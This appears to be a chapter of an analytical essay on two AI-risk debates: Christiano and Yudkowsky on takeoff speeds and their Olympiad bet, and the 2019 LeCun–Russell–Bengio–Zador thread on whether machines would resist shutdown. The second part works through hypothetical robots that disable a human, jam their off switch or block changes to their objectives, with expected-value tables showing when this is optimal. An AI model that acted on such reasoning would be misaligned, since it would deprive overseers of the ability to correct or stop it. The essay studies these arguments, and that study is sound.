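Output that doubles in four years grows by an average of about 19 per cent a year, while output that doubles in one year grows by 100 per cent. Christiano put world growth in 2021 at 3 or 4 per cent, which doubles output roughly every twenty years. Growth need not be even over the four years. If output grew by 8, 14, 22 and 35 per cent in successive years, it would have doubled, so a further doubling in the fifth year would make the takeoff slow. If it grew by 4, 5, 6 and 7 per cent and then by 100, the takeoff would be fast, because output would not have doubled in the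 four years before.

The blogger Scott Alexander summarised the debate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. By his account, Christiano expected slow takeoff mainly because whenever people can build something remarkable, they could probably have built a slightly worse but still remarkable version a little earlier. Christiano still gave fast takeoff about one chance in three.

Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 without any agreed measure, so this was an advance. In the log of his talk with Christiano, Yudkowsky accepted the terms on the condition that an AI consuming the solar system within days would count as the first one-year doubling. He wrote that he would then happily argue that no four-year doubling would come before it, so a four-year doubling before it would count against him.

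Nothing comparable could count against Christiano's view in time to be useful. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near 5 per cent until an AI killed everybody within seconds, which would leave nobody to measure output. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, noticed the problem when he commented on the log of Ngo and Yudkowsky's discussion. He found one of Yudkowsky's arguments fair and moved somewhat towards fast takeoff in Christiano's sense, but then realised that people in such a world would presumably die before output had doubled in a year.

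The word "slow" also caused trouble. Christiano used the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress" because, in a slow takeoff, weaker AI systems transform the economy before the strongest ones arrive. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous, since people who expected a slow takeoff usually expected AI's large effects to come later. Both were right, because Christiano was counting back from the arrival of superintelligence and Yudkowsky was counting forward from 2021.

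In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander later compared such a takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but which nobody would want to ski down. He was discussing Tom Davidson's report for the funder Open Philanthropy, which measured takeoff by AI's capabilities rather than by economic growth. Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. He estimated about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year, and he thought "slow takeoff" was a misnomer for that.

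### Four questions under one name

In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen lists takeoff speed among the widely used concepts he wishes people relied on less, and calls Christiano's dividing line arbitrary. The term "takeoff speed" is difficult partly because it covers at least four questions, and Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about all of them.

| Question | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
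| How will AI come to speed up AI research? | Step by step, with modest help before great help | Perhaps with almost no stage in between |
| Will abilities jump? | Rarely, where many people are investing | Yes, once somebody finds what makes intelligence general |
| Will the economy speed up first? | Probably | No, because regulation and slow adoption will hold it back |
| Will one project get far ahead? | Not easily, against rivals who have spent trillions | Quite possibly, with an odd prototype |

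Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A commenter who appears to be Christiano showed this with a simple model, in reply to the web post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*. The model assumes that AI can replace people completely, so total output is human output plus AI output. Human output is set at 1, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling comes when AI output rises from 1 to 3 and the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was only 1/81, so the total rose from just over 1 to 2 in those four years, and ordinary growth in human output would make that a full doubling. Takeoff therefore only just counts as slow, because output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one.

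If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling comes when total output rises from 1.5 to 3. Total output grows by only about half in the four years before that, plus ordinary growth, so takeoff counts as fast. Output doesn't jump suddenly in either case. The same commenter said he had put the probability of fast takeoff at 30 per cent when he wrote the original essay and would now put it at 40 to 50 per cent.

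A feedback loop also need not involve a jump. Christiano argued in his essay that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered with the example of a nuclear pile, in which each neutron releases others and a tiny, smooth change can lead to very different outcomes. If each neutron releases 0.999 more on average, then after ten thousand rounds about one neutron remains for every 22,000 at the start. If each releases 1.001, there are about 22,000 for every one at the start.

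Christiano replied that the important measure was how fast people and AI worked together. He argued that AI would overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, and he saw no reason for this to happen only once AI could double its abilities in ten seconds. If the first doubling of research speed took a year, the next might take six months and the one after that three. He therefore expected an intelligence explosion too, but one that people could see coming.

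Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI research, and asked, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed task was falling. Yudkowsky thought this would be cool to measure but not obviously relevant to anything important. They dropped the idea, although it was the most practical proposal either made that evening.

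### Ngo asks what the theory has predicted

Ngo began from Yudkowsky's admission that he had overestimated how much AI would need to redesign itself to become powerful. Larger amounts of computing had made it powerful without that. Ngo suggested that Yudkowsky might also have overestimated the importance of another compelling idea, that very capable AI will choose its actions by their consequences. Much of Yudkowsky's pessimism rested on this idea.

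Yudkowsky answered that he had made a correct argument about the wrong subject. He said his claims about self-improvement were still true of self-improving AI, but other things happened first. Ngo replied that the argument had also implicitly assumed that nothing else would make self-improvement less relevant, and that this premise made the argument incorrect. "Sure," Yudkowsky wrote, and added that people should learn to state such premises explicitly.

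Yudkowsky and Ngo did less well with expected utility theory. In this theory, an agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky thought any sufficiently capable mind would work roughly like this. Ngo asked him which successful predictions supported this view.

Yudkowsky said there were few predictions of expected utility theory to point to, because somebody has usually already predicted the same things on shallower grounds. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. A critic dismisses this as common sense, he said, even though no other theory of the mind specifically predicts it. Similarly, expected utility theory predicts that people want some things more than others and act on what they expect to happen.

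Ngo did not deny that such facts fit expected utility theory. But he argued that the theory of evolution had also led people to new predictions, as had probability theory through results such as the central limit theorem. If expected utility was as deep as Yudkowsky believed, it should have been useful somewhere unexpected. Ngo added that people easily overrate a theory that fits what they already know, and that testing it on something new is the best known protection against this.

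Yudkowsky replied that only two general problem-solvers were known, natural selection and human beings, and that everyone had already seen what both could do. With so little evidence, a forecaster should be less confident but still has to guess. Yudkowsky also asked why Ngo had not made the same demand of "Takeoff Speeds", much of which explained why its theories need not fit the evidence from human evolution. His complaint about double standards was reasonable, but it did not supply a prediction.

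Yudkowsky and Ngo were each partly right. An observation favors one theory over another to the extent that it was more probable under the first, and in principle it does not matter whether the observation came before the theory. Yudkowsky was therefore right that familiar facts can count as evidence. But Ngo also expected people to want things and make plans, so those facts could not favor either man's view of future AI. New predictions also have the advantage that nobody can adjust the reasoning to fit a result that nobody knows yet.

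Yudkowsky and Ngo were repeating themselves, so Nate Soares, the moderator and Yudkowsky's colleague, suggested that each paraphrase the other until the other was satisfied. Yudkowsky said he would find it hard, because he found "epistemic helplessness" painful to type out. Ngo liked the idea but was also happy to change the subject, and they did. Soares thought they had nearly reached the main question of which conclusions a person may draw from which observations. Hanson and Yudkowsky had stopped at much the same question in 2008.

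### Reasons for not being specific

Ngo had more trouble getting numbers. Yudkowsky had written that the remaining hope was a "miracle", by which he meant a surprise worth preparing for, but Ngo took it to mean an event of negligible probability. When Ngo asked how likely a miracle was to save us, Yudkowsky said that he did not find such probabilities helpful and would probably not publish one if he had it, but that the chance was less than 10 per cent.

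Ngo next asked for the most impressive technology that Yudkowsky expected to see on sale before AI killed everyone. Yudkowsky said this was incredibly hard to predict, since even in 2014 he had not known that computers would beat the best Go players within two years. He would not be surprised by animated companions that could hold humanlike conversations. He was more definite that economic growth would stay on trend and that no one could get an AI to make two strawberries identical down to their cells without the world ending. He had said that he expected AI to kill everyone before self-driving cars went on sale, but two months later he called this incautious and weakened "expect" to something like "would not be surprised".

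In a later session with Ngo, Yudkowsky gave another reason for holding back. He had specific ideas about how to build general intelligence. If a theory of that kind was true, "it is a disservice to Earth to speak it", because somebody might use it, and if it was false, any argument based on it would be unsound. The risk that somebody might use a true theory is a serious reason for silence, and a speaker can hold it in good faith. But listeners still cannot check his ideas, so they cannot give them the weight that Yudkowsky did.

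Ngo looked for a test that would not require secrets. He proposed giving people at the tenth percentile of intelligence an economics textbook for a month, then asking them and the language model GPT-3 basic questions, such as what inflation is. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had not learned from textbooks, and that a fair comparison would have people read a thousand online arguments and imitate them. Ngo then imagined a later model that could debate well against an economics professor. Yudkowsky said this would show no ability to do science if the model was repeating points it had read. He thought many published papers did little more than this, so even an AI whose papers passed peer review would not necessarily count against his view. Ngo said this position was not unreasonable but made it harder to find tests on which they disagreed.

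Ngo and Yudkowsky's discussion produced one prediction. Ngo thought that AI without general intelligence might become better at science than the least able people. Yudkowsky suspected that it would stop improving before it reached that level, and that it would be odd if AIs could converse and run companies for long without being much good at science. Ngo called this a strong prediction, but they did not write down a test for it.

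### Looking for something to bet on

Before his talk with Christiano on 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky went through "Takeoff Speeds" passage by passage. He complained that the essay treated smooth progress as the default and that it then showed each counterexample might not apply. He asked what readers would think of an essay that instead assumed fast takeoff and looked for flaws in every argument for slow takeoff.

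Yudkowsky's favorite counterexample was the step from chimpanzees to humans. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting for technology, whereas AI developers select for usefulness and so would not miss a large, easy improvement. Yudkowsky replied that human evolution still showed that a small change in design can bring a huge gain in ability. Alexander, an onlooker, wrote that Christiano had convinced him not to put much weight on the chimpanzee comparison. He was less impressed by the rest of the argument over precedents, in which Yudkowsky kept returning to atomic bombs and the Wright brothers, and Christiano to chess programs and the Industrial Revolution.

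Christiano wanted to stop exchanging precedents. Yudkowsky often said that events would surprise people like Christiano, and Christiano thought that anyone who planned to claim this afterwards had to state his own expectations beforehand. This rule about commitments applied to Christiano too, and he offered a series of forecasts.

He began with Codex, OpenAI's new program for writing computer code. Christiano expected it to earn under 10 million dollars a year at first and then to double its income annually. Yudkowsky would not have been surprised if it stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. He said he might be willing to bet on "literally anything else" but Christiano's curve. Christiano wanted to bet on whether income would end up above or below a single figure, but could not find a suitable one. They could instead have each stated the chance that income would fall within a range.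 Starting from 10 million in 2022, Christiano's curve gives 80 million in 2025, so the range for that year could have been, say, 40 to 160 million. If Yudkowsky thought so many outcomes were plausible, he should have given that range a lower probability than Christiano did.

Christiano also predicted that the chipmaker Nvidia would lose ground to other companies exposed to AI, because it could not keep its prices so far above its costs. He admitted that he had lost the same bet the year before, when his other chip shares rose 50 per cent and Nvidia's rose 70. Yudkowsky made no counter-prediction, so Christiano said he could not later claim that reality had proved him right.

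They came closest to agreeing on a bet about economic growth. Christiano thought it very likely that the world economy would grow by 10 per cent in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude recoveries from a pandemic, but agreed that growth of that size, clearly due to AI, would look like Christiano's forecast coming true. Christiano wrote to him, "But you don't get to win until doom," and it was unclear how Yudkowsky could be paid then.

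By then Christiano had worked out why he and Yudkowsky kept failing to agree on a bet. He had supposed that if a world-ending AI could appear from nowhere, products worth 100 billion dollars a year should sometimes appear from nowhere too. Yudkowsky did not expect this, because he thought regulators and cautious companies would keep most inventions from earning much. They therefore could not use money to measure progress, which ruled out most of the predictions on which they differed. Christiano accepted that two worldviews might agree about everything observable until very late, but he thought Yudkowsky should then stop claiming that his worldview had made great predictions.

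### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky found a question that would resolve within four years, whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In this yearly contest, school students try to solve six hard problems over two days. Christiano set out the terms early in 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the contest could earn gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the time limits and other conditions of the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing competition for machines. Christiano put the chance below 8 per cent and Yudkowsky above 16.

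Christiano also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem in any of those years at less than 4 per cent. He counted the sixth problem as the hardest, but would use the third if the sixth was geometry, or if the sixth was algebra and the third combinatorics. The stake was what Christiano called epistemic credit rather than money, and Yudkowsky would earn none for a silver or bronze medal.

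Even these terms left gaps. The Grand Challenge required developers to publish their program before the contest, which Yudkowsky thought had nothing to do with ability. He had also spoken of AI having the capability by the end of 2025, which would have allowed five more months. On the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he had framed the bet with the earlier deadline and Yudkowsky had not proposed another. Christiano also said he would concede whether or not the AI worked in ordinary language.

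In July 2024 an AI reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored at gold-medal level. Each solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth, a combinatorics problem that was the hardest by Christiano's rule. Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet on a gold medal, and the market paid out, but his prediction about the hardest problem held.

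### What one result is worth

Christiano decided to treat Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16 per cent and his own as 8. A gold medal was therefore twice as probable on Yudkowsky's view, so if one was won, an observer who had trusted the two men equally should favour Yudkowsky's view by odds of two to one.

| Outcome | Probability, Yudkowsky | Probability, Christiano | Likelihood ratio | Observer who began at 50 per cent |
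|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 16% | 8% | 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky | 67% for Yudkowsky |
| No gold | 84% | 92% | 1.1 to 1 for Christiano | 52% for Christiano |

A ratio of two to one is one bit of evidence, since each bit doubles the odds. The ratio in the second row is about an eighth of a bit. Yudkowsky therefore stood to gain about eight times as much as he stood to lose, which is fair because he was less likely to win.

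Christiano at first wrote that if Yudkowsky won the bet, people should give him twice as much weight as Christiano as an expert. A commenter objected that this was far too much and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Neither man had spent more than a few hours on the question, and their guesses about a mathematics contest were only loosely connected to their theories of AI, which observers wanted to compare. Christiano agreed that doubling was unreasonable as general advice and moved the passage to a footnote.

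The commenter was right about the direction, whatever the exact factor. Suppose an observer thinks gold had a 13 per cent chance if Yudkowsky's theory is true and an 11 per cent chance if Christiano's is. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, so a gold raises the observer's credence in Yudkowsky's theory from 50 per cent to 54.

Christiano also said in advance that gold might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 per cent to 50. Combined with his 8 per cent overall chance of gold, this implies that he thought gold about 13 per cent likely if a hard takeoff was coming and about 6 per cent likely if not. Yet he also wrote that the bet had little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem-proving. These statements are in tension, though he did say that he would update somewhat less if the AI failed on the hardest problems,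 as it did.

AI won gold sooner than Christiano expected, but it had reached silver the year before, which further complicates the result. Christiano predicts intermediate steps of this kind, and Yudkowsky's theory does not require them. Yudkowsky had not expected gold either, since he gave it a 16 per cent chance. One commenter who guessed 30 per cent deserves more credit than either of them. After the news, another reader admitted to having "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

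Unlike the rest of the conversation, the bet fixed its terms before the event, and it led Christiano to concede in public to Yudkowsky, with whom he had agreed about very little. Its weakness was the choice of question. They had picked the Olympiad because they happened to disagree about it and it would resolve soon. Christiano said that they could find no disagreement on many questions closer to their real dispute. Observers would have learned more from ten modest bets on coding, investment and scientific research.

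### Has a slow takeoff begun?

By 2026 some people were saying the world was in the early stages of Christiano's slow takeoff. In May, users of LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate had taken place, argued about whether this was true. One asked what evidence from the past eight years could have changed anyone's mind, since world output had not doubled in four years and AI had not visibly affected it. By Christiano's definition, takeoff had not started. Others on the forum have found the smoothness of AI progress mildly surprising but irrelevant, and one offered to bet at two to one that Christiano's central predictions would fail.

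They were partly answering different questions. Steady improvement in what AI can do is evidence about sudden jumps in ability, but the definition concerns economic growth. Nobody can use the definition to classify a takeoff until one of the two doublings has happened, either.

This definition gives odd results if economists' forecasts are right. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, say that AI's abilities are already exploding but consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next ten to fifteen years. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, describe an "extreme" scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Even then, growth reaches only 15 per cent a year, below the 19 per cent needed to double output in four years. If superintelligent AI arrived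 during such a period and then doubled output within a year, the takeoff would count as fast, even though these economists expect AI to change the economy slowly. If output never doubled within a year, the takeoff would not count as fast, however capable AI became.

In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) proposes measuring progress in physical technology instead. She supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. Yudkowsky's objection about regulators has less force against this measure, because a laboratory can build a better battery before anyone has permission to sell it.

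## LeCun, Russell, Bengio and Zador, 2019: a public exchange on whether machines would resist shutdown

In September 2019 four researchers argued about instrumental drives in the comments under a Facebook post by Yann LeCun, who worked at Facebook. The post linked to an article he had written with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought they had missed the main reason for concern. Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep learning, asked questions and summed up. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the comments.

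In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, LeCun and Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because our ancestors used intelligence to rise within the group. Orangutans are intelligent, but the females do not seek dominance. In LeCun and Zador's view, animals have survival instincts because natural selection favoured them, but AI has not been through natural selection, so people can give it whatever goals they like. They thought that AI weapons and lost jobs deserved more worry than a robot takeover.

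LeCun and Zador did not discuss Bostrom's argument that even an agent that places no value on survival has a reason to stay in existence. They showed that AI would lack one source of self-preservation but did not rule out others. Elliot Olds, an early commenter, wrote that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown because it would interfere with that goal, and that LeCun had never addressed this directly.

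### The coffee robot

Russell replied to Olds with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human has some probability, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said the robot would necessarily press the button, without any hatred, desire for power or survival instinct. He added, "This point cannot be addressed because it's a simple mathematical observation."

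The mathematical model is a Markov decision process, which lists the situations an agent can be in, the actions open to it, and the probability and reward of each result. The optimal plan has the highest expected reward. Suppose the coffee is worth 1, nothing else is worth anything, and the human switches the robot off with probability 0.01. If the robot leaves the human alone, its expected reward is 0.99. If it disables the human, it is certain to get the coffee and its expected reward is 1, so the optimal plan is to disable the human.

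The answer can change if the robot incurs a penalty for disabling the human. Let *p* be the probability of being switched off and *c* the penalty. Leaving the human alone is worth 1 − *p* and disabling the human is worth 1 − *c*, so the robot disables the human only if *c* is smaller than *p*. In Russell's version *c* is zero, so any chance of shutdown is enough to make the robot disable the human. If *p* is 0.01, any penalty above 0.01 makes the robot leave the human alone.

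| Version of the example | Leave the human alone | Disable the human | Better choice for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's, with a 1% chance of shutdown | 0.99 | 1 | Disable |
| The same, with a penalty of 0.02 for disabling | 0.99 | 0.98 | Leave alone |
| No penalty, but a 5% chance that other people then stop the robot | 0.99 | 0.95 | Leave alone |
| A penalty of 0.02 and a 20% chance of shutdown | 0.80 | 0.98 | Disable |

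Russell had therefore shown that if a robot cares only about coffee and can disable the human without penalty, it will. LeCun never found a mistake in this, but he disputed that anyone would build such a robot. Both men could be right, but for much of the thread each defended his own claim as if the other had denied it.

The word "instinct" added to the confusion. An instinct is usually built in, and LeCun and Zador had denied that AI would have one. The Russell robot's reason to stay on comes from its task, so it is not an instinct in that sense. Yet Russell had earlier told *Vanity Fair* that LeCun's denial of a "self-preservation instinct" was mathematically false, and LeCun wrote that the coffee robot's instinct would disappear once it had delivered the coffee.

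### LeCun's five replies

When Bengio asked LeCun what he made of Russell's point, LeCun gave five answers:

1. Once the robot has brought the coffee, it has no more reason to protect itself, and people can turn it off.
2. Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without terms in them to keep people safe.
3. Only someone incompetent would leave out a way of adding new terms later, as education and laws do for people.
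4. Physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and it would be vulnerable to attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a person but can still kill one.
5. A second machine built solely to neutralise the first would always win, given similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones.

The first answer is correct for an errand that ends. It does not cover Russell's case, in which a person wants to stop the robot on its way to the kitchen, or Olds's trading system, whose work is never finished. LeCun offered the fourth and fifth answers as further defences in case the safeguards failed, but gave no evidence that a specialised machine would win every time.

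His case therefore rested mainly on the second and third. The second is the penalty *c*, and the table shows that it can work. LeCun compared Russell's argument to a warning that cars without brakes will kill people, and asked why anyone would be so stupid as to leave out the brakes. Richard Mallah, another commenter, gave two reasons other than stupidity. There are too many caveats to write each one into an objective, and companies have strong incentives to sell AI before it is safe enough. This was the most direct answer to LeCun's question, and LeCun did not reply to it.

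The third answer assumes that the machine will let people change its objective. Omohundro had predicted that a goal-seeking system would resist this. If a new term would make the coffee robot fetch less coffee, for example, the robot does better by its present objective if it prevents the change. Bengio raised the possibility that future systems could foil attempts to set their objectives. LeCun replied that people could build equally powerful AI to set them, rather like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, which judges whether another program's output, such as an image, looks real.

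Bengio, who knew these networks well, was not reassured. He said judges that learn their standards tend to be biased, and that a program trained against a fixed judge ends up producing a single kind of output. By the same reasoning, an AI trained to satisfy a fixed judge of good behaviour might find actions that the judge wrongly approves of. LeCun did not answer this point, which was the best technical one in the thread because it concerned existing programs that anybody could test.

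*Fetch The Coffee!*, an essay posted a month later, gave LeCun a stronger argument than any of his five. It distinguishes two machines that Russell's example treats as one. The first is like a robot vacuum cleaner with a cup holder, whose programmers have decided in advance what fetching coffee involves. It might scald someone by accident, but it cannot devise a plan to harm them. The second is a general servant that can follow a request it has never heard before. It has to work out whose coffee is meant, how much to bring, and that it should not freeze the coffee to avoid spills or take a needlessly long route. A machine that can infer all this from general principles might well infer from them that killing someone would defeat the purpose of the errand. Its designers would then get some safeguards without having to build them separately.

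Language models have since made this argument more plausible, because they interpret everyday requests sensibly even though nobody wrote out the answers for them. But a machine can understand what people want without acting on it. One reader of the essay objected that the servant's real objective would be something like satisfying requests, and that any danger would come from that objective. The reader imagined the servant breeding creatures whose requests are very easy to satisfy.

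### Zador's force field

Zador doubted that switching off the human was the best plan. A robot that was not all-powerful would risk retaliation, perhaps from "protector robots" built for the purpose. An all-powerful one would have countless other ways to stay safe, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. He concluded that killing all humans would almost never be the best plan.

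The risk of retaliation works like LeCun's penalty, as the third row of the table shows, but it protects people less as robots become stronger, because retaliation threatens a stronger robot less. The force field supports Russell, who replied that a robot that stops anyone from ever switching it off is one of the things researchers are trying to avoid. The dispute was about plans that prevent shutdown, including the force field, but Zador was counting only plans that kill people.

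Extending the example shows the difficulty this raises for LeCun's safeguards. Suppose the designers set a penalty of 0.5 for disabling the human but do not foresee that the robot can also jam its switch. Jamming is worth 1 and leaving everything alone is still worth 0.99, so the robot jams the switch. The designers have protected the human but still cannot turn the robot off. They would have to penalize every method of preventing shutdown by more than the robot gains from it, including methods they have not thought of.

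Zador later put his doubt better. He wrote that somebody asked for two numbers that add up to 4 could answer 642 and −638, which is correct but not a natural or likely answer. This was a fair challenge, because a toy model can prove that a danger is possible, but showing that the machines people build are likely to be dangerous in the same way requires a further argument.

### Insults and sarcasm

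LeCun complained in his first reply that Russell had called him stupid in *Vanity Fair*. In the passage he quoted, Russell had called the point "so obvious" and said people had explained it to LeCun "in very simple terms". This was condescending, but it did not include the word "stupid". LeCun then wrote that the argument would matter only in a fantasy world where people could design superintelligent machines yet be "ridiculously stupid" enough to give them "moronic" objectives.

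LeCun's wording did more harm than ordinary rudeness because it made it sound as if only a fool could build a machine with a bad objective. The open question was how often competent people do so, and anyone who answered that they do it all the time then seemed to be insulting them.

Sarcasm also made the replies harder to follow. When Zador questioned the optimal plan, Russell thanked him for "clearing that up" and asked whether 2+2 was no longer 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. He called Zador's solution terrifying and said that the NRA, the American gun lobby, would approve. LeCun could not tell whether Russell was criticizing him or Zador, so he defended his own list in case he was the target. Russell never explained his objection to armed protector robots, and Bengio had to infer it from the joke.

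Russell's statement that nobody could address his point was also unhelpful, although it was true of the mathematics. He had met the burden of proof for his conditional claim, but not for the claim that real AI systems would resemble the coffee robot. LeCun doubted the second claim, and Russell argued for it only later in the thread.

### Bengio sums up

After about a dozen comments, Bengio wrote that they were "making some progress towards a healthy debate" and summarised the positions. In his summary, LeCun and Zador thought people would be stupid to build in an instinct for dominance. Russell answered that dangerous behaviour could arise without one, from imperfect objectives and the subgoals a machine sets itself. LeCun and Zador thought people would program in rules to prevent that. Russell doubted that the rules would ever be complete, and thought a powerful AI could exploit the gaps,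 as powerful companies do when they act legally but immorally. Bengio presented his reading of the NRA remark as an inference.

He then suggested that the two sides might differ less about the facts than about how much risk to accept. LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, and Russell might not. Neither side had given a number, so this was a guess, but a helpful one. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone means eight million expected deaths. Two people could agree on that probability in an inquiry and still disagree, in deliberation, about how much to spend on reducing it.

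The first concession of the thread came when Zador agreed with much of the summary and accepted that aligning a machine's objectives with human values was important and unsolved. LeCun corrected two details. He said that societies had been designing objectives for superhuman entities such as corporations for a very long time, and that the defensive machines would be more like police than soldiers, with authority only over other AI systems.

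In 2008 Hanson had written out Yudkowsky's argument, and Yudkowsky had neither accepted nor corrected his version. Bengio's position was easier because he belonged to neither camp and agreed with both on something. After his summary, people stopped asking who had insulted whom and began to discuss examples, though one thread is not enough to show that the summary caused the improvement.

### Did Facebook prove Russell right?

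LeCun said that objectives need a mechanism for changing them quickly, and that Facebook had one. He said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell said that this example proved his own point. Facebook's platform was not very intelligent, he wrote, but its enormous daily audience made it very powerful, and the company had still given it the wrong objective.

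The Facebook example is a valid counterexample to LeCun's second answer, because Facebook employed competent people, LeCun among them, who still gave a powerful system an objective that they later abandoned. It does not work against his third answer, because the engineers noticed the problem and changed the objective, as LeCun said people would. It is also not evidence about shutdown, because the software that ranked posts had no way to stop an engineer from editing it, even if doing so would have brought more clicks. Russell tried to address this by saying that nobody could switch the system off because it belonged to a profit-maximising corporation, but this is a claim about companies and their managers.

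LeCun also said that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell had a better counterexample to this statement, climate change. He replied that nobody designed it, and that it came from companies pursuing profit, which had foreseen global warming decades earlier and campaigned successfully to go on burning fossil fuels. LeCun could have questioned whether climate change threatens human existence, but he did not respond to the example.

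Russell wanted to stop building machines with a fixed, known objective, which he called the standard model of AI. A machine should instead be uncertain about what people want and avoid disturbing things whose value is unclear to it. Suppose the coffee robot believes that people usually reach for the switch when it is about to do harm. When it sees a hand moving towards the switch, it assigns a 90 per cent chance to harm worth −1 and a 10 per cent chance to coffee worth 1. Carrying on is worth −0.8 and being switched off is worth 0, so it allows the shutdown. This works only while the robot is unsure, because if it became certain that the coffee was harmless, it would again lose by being switched off.

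LeCun denied that the standard model described the AI of 2019. He said that nearly every system was trained in advance and then carried out its task "with no regards to the objective", so it could not think up a new strategy. A trained photo-labelling program, for example, does not look for ways to label more photographs. LeCun was largely right about such programs, and Russell's claim that the argument covered pretty much all present-day AI was too broad.

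### The list Russell did not answer

Near the end, LeCun listed four points on which he and Russell might agree: nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives; objectives must therefore be open to change; people must change them whenever bad effects emerge; and there should be an easy way to train a machine in minor matters by interacting with it, as people educate children. He thought they might still disagree about the risk of accidentally producing systems powerful enough to threaten humanity, with objectives that were bad and "(somehow) un-modifiable".

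This was close to a crux, and the word "somehow" needed examining. Russell's coffee argument suggests that an objective might become impossible to modify because a capable machine would prevent the modification. Russell did not reply to the list, but if he had accepted its four points, he and LeCun could have discussed what abilities a machine would need to stop its engineers from changing its objective.

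In the thread's last comment, Bengio wrote that when agents were weak, mistakes in their objectives did limited, local damage. More powerful agents can exploit such mistakes more easily and do more damage, he argued, which leaves people less time and warning to react. LeCun's third point, that people should correct bad effects when they emerge, depends on having that time, so the dispute about drives was partly about takeoff speed.

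### Turner's missing question

Alex Turner, a researcher who had spent that summer trying to prove a theorem about instrumental convergence, followed the thread with frustration. He later wrote that it was "really, really confused" and that he did not think people had significantly changed their minds. In his view, nobody realised they should have been debating how probable it is, given an environment and people's beliefs about the objective a machine will have, that seeking power is the optimal plan, or that the machine learns to seek it. Turner's later theorems address when seeking power is optimal.

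It would have exposed the weakness in several of the arguments. Russell had shown only that shutdown resistance is optimal for one objective in one environment. Zador's remark that killing was optimal in almost no scenario concerned the wrong probability. LeCun argued that subgoals are much weaker drives than built-in objectives, because otherwise orangutans would try to dominate. Turner replied that orangutans show only that some minds do not seek power, and that engineers might not find such minds easy to build. He granted that a related argument was good: if nature has produced some intelligent animals that seek power and others that do not, and designers want the second kind, it is not obvious why they should end up with the first.

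In a comment on *Fetch The Coffee!*, Turner compared LeCun to someone who has a proof that typing random characters into a computer will probably make it explode. This person says that nobody would be dumb enough to type at random, then sits down to type a paper. A reply suggested that LeCun instead thought most inputs were harmless and only a narrow band of stupid ones were dangerous. Neither side had stated this disagreement so clearly in the thread.

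One comment under *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* recommended the thread to newcomers who wanted to know where leading researchers stood. Another reader learned from it that some experts were not worried because they expected alignment to be easy and expected to control a machine well enough to cover any gaps. Turner thought newcomers were more likely to come away disoriented. Both the recommendation and Turner's objection seem fair, because the thread accurately records what its participants believed but is a poor introduction to the theory they were discussing.

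### Whether AI should have goals

In 2019 LeCun said that until there was "a hint of a beginning of a design" for autonomous, intelligent machines, he and the others were arguing about the sex of angels. He gave much the same answer in *Yann LeCun*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, though he allowed that the question was useful as a thought experiment about human ethics. In 2022 he published a design, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence", for a machine with a built-in module, the Intrinsic Cost, that determines what it tries to avoid. *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* meets his 2019 condition by addressing this particular design. It argues that a machine built on his rough ideas for the module would probably try to escape human control and seek power. It also says that nobody knows how to write a cost function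 that gives strong reason to expect a controllable machine that can also do difficult research, and it invites LeCun to try.

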